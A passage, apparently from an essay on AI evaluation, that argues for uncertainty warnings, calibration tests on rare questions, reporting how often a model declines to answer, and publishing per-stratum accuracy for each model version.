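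If each answer carries a signal of uncertainty, users don't have to judge rarity themselves. In the earlier example of checking model A's answers, a user lost 156 minutes per 100 questions by checking nothing and 86 by checking exactly the rare ones. Suppose a warning appears on 80% of rare questions and, by mistake, on 5% of frequent ones, whether or not the answer is wrong. A user who checks only the answers with a warning makes about nine checks and loses 106 minutes in total, so even this rough signal provides most of the saving that comes from checking exactly the rare ones.

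Developers would need to test the confidence signal on rare questions alone, which again requires enough of them in the test. If model A reported 96% confidence in every answer, it would seem well calibrated overall.

Evaluators should also report how often the model declines to answer. Counting "I don't know" as an error rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue, but leaving declined questions out of the score rewards a model for avoiding difficult questions. If model A declined every rare question, it would be right on 98% of the questions it answered, and readers would need a separate figure to see that it answered none of the rare ones.

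These reports need regular updates, partly because users may not notice improvements on their own. Gans describes a trap in which people stop using a model for tasks where it once failed, and so never learn that a later version can do them. If the accuracy in each stratum were published with every new version, a user who gave up on questions about old ovens could see when it is worth trying again.
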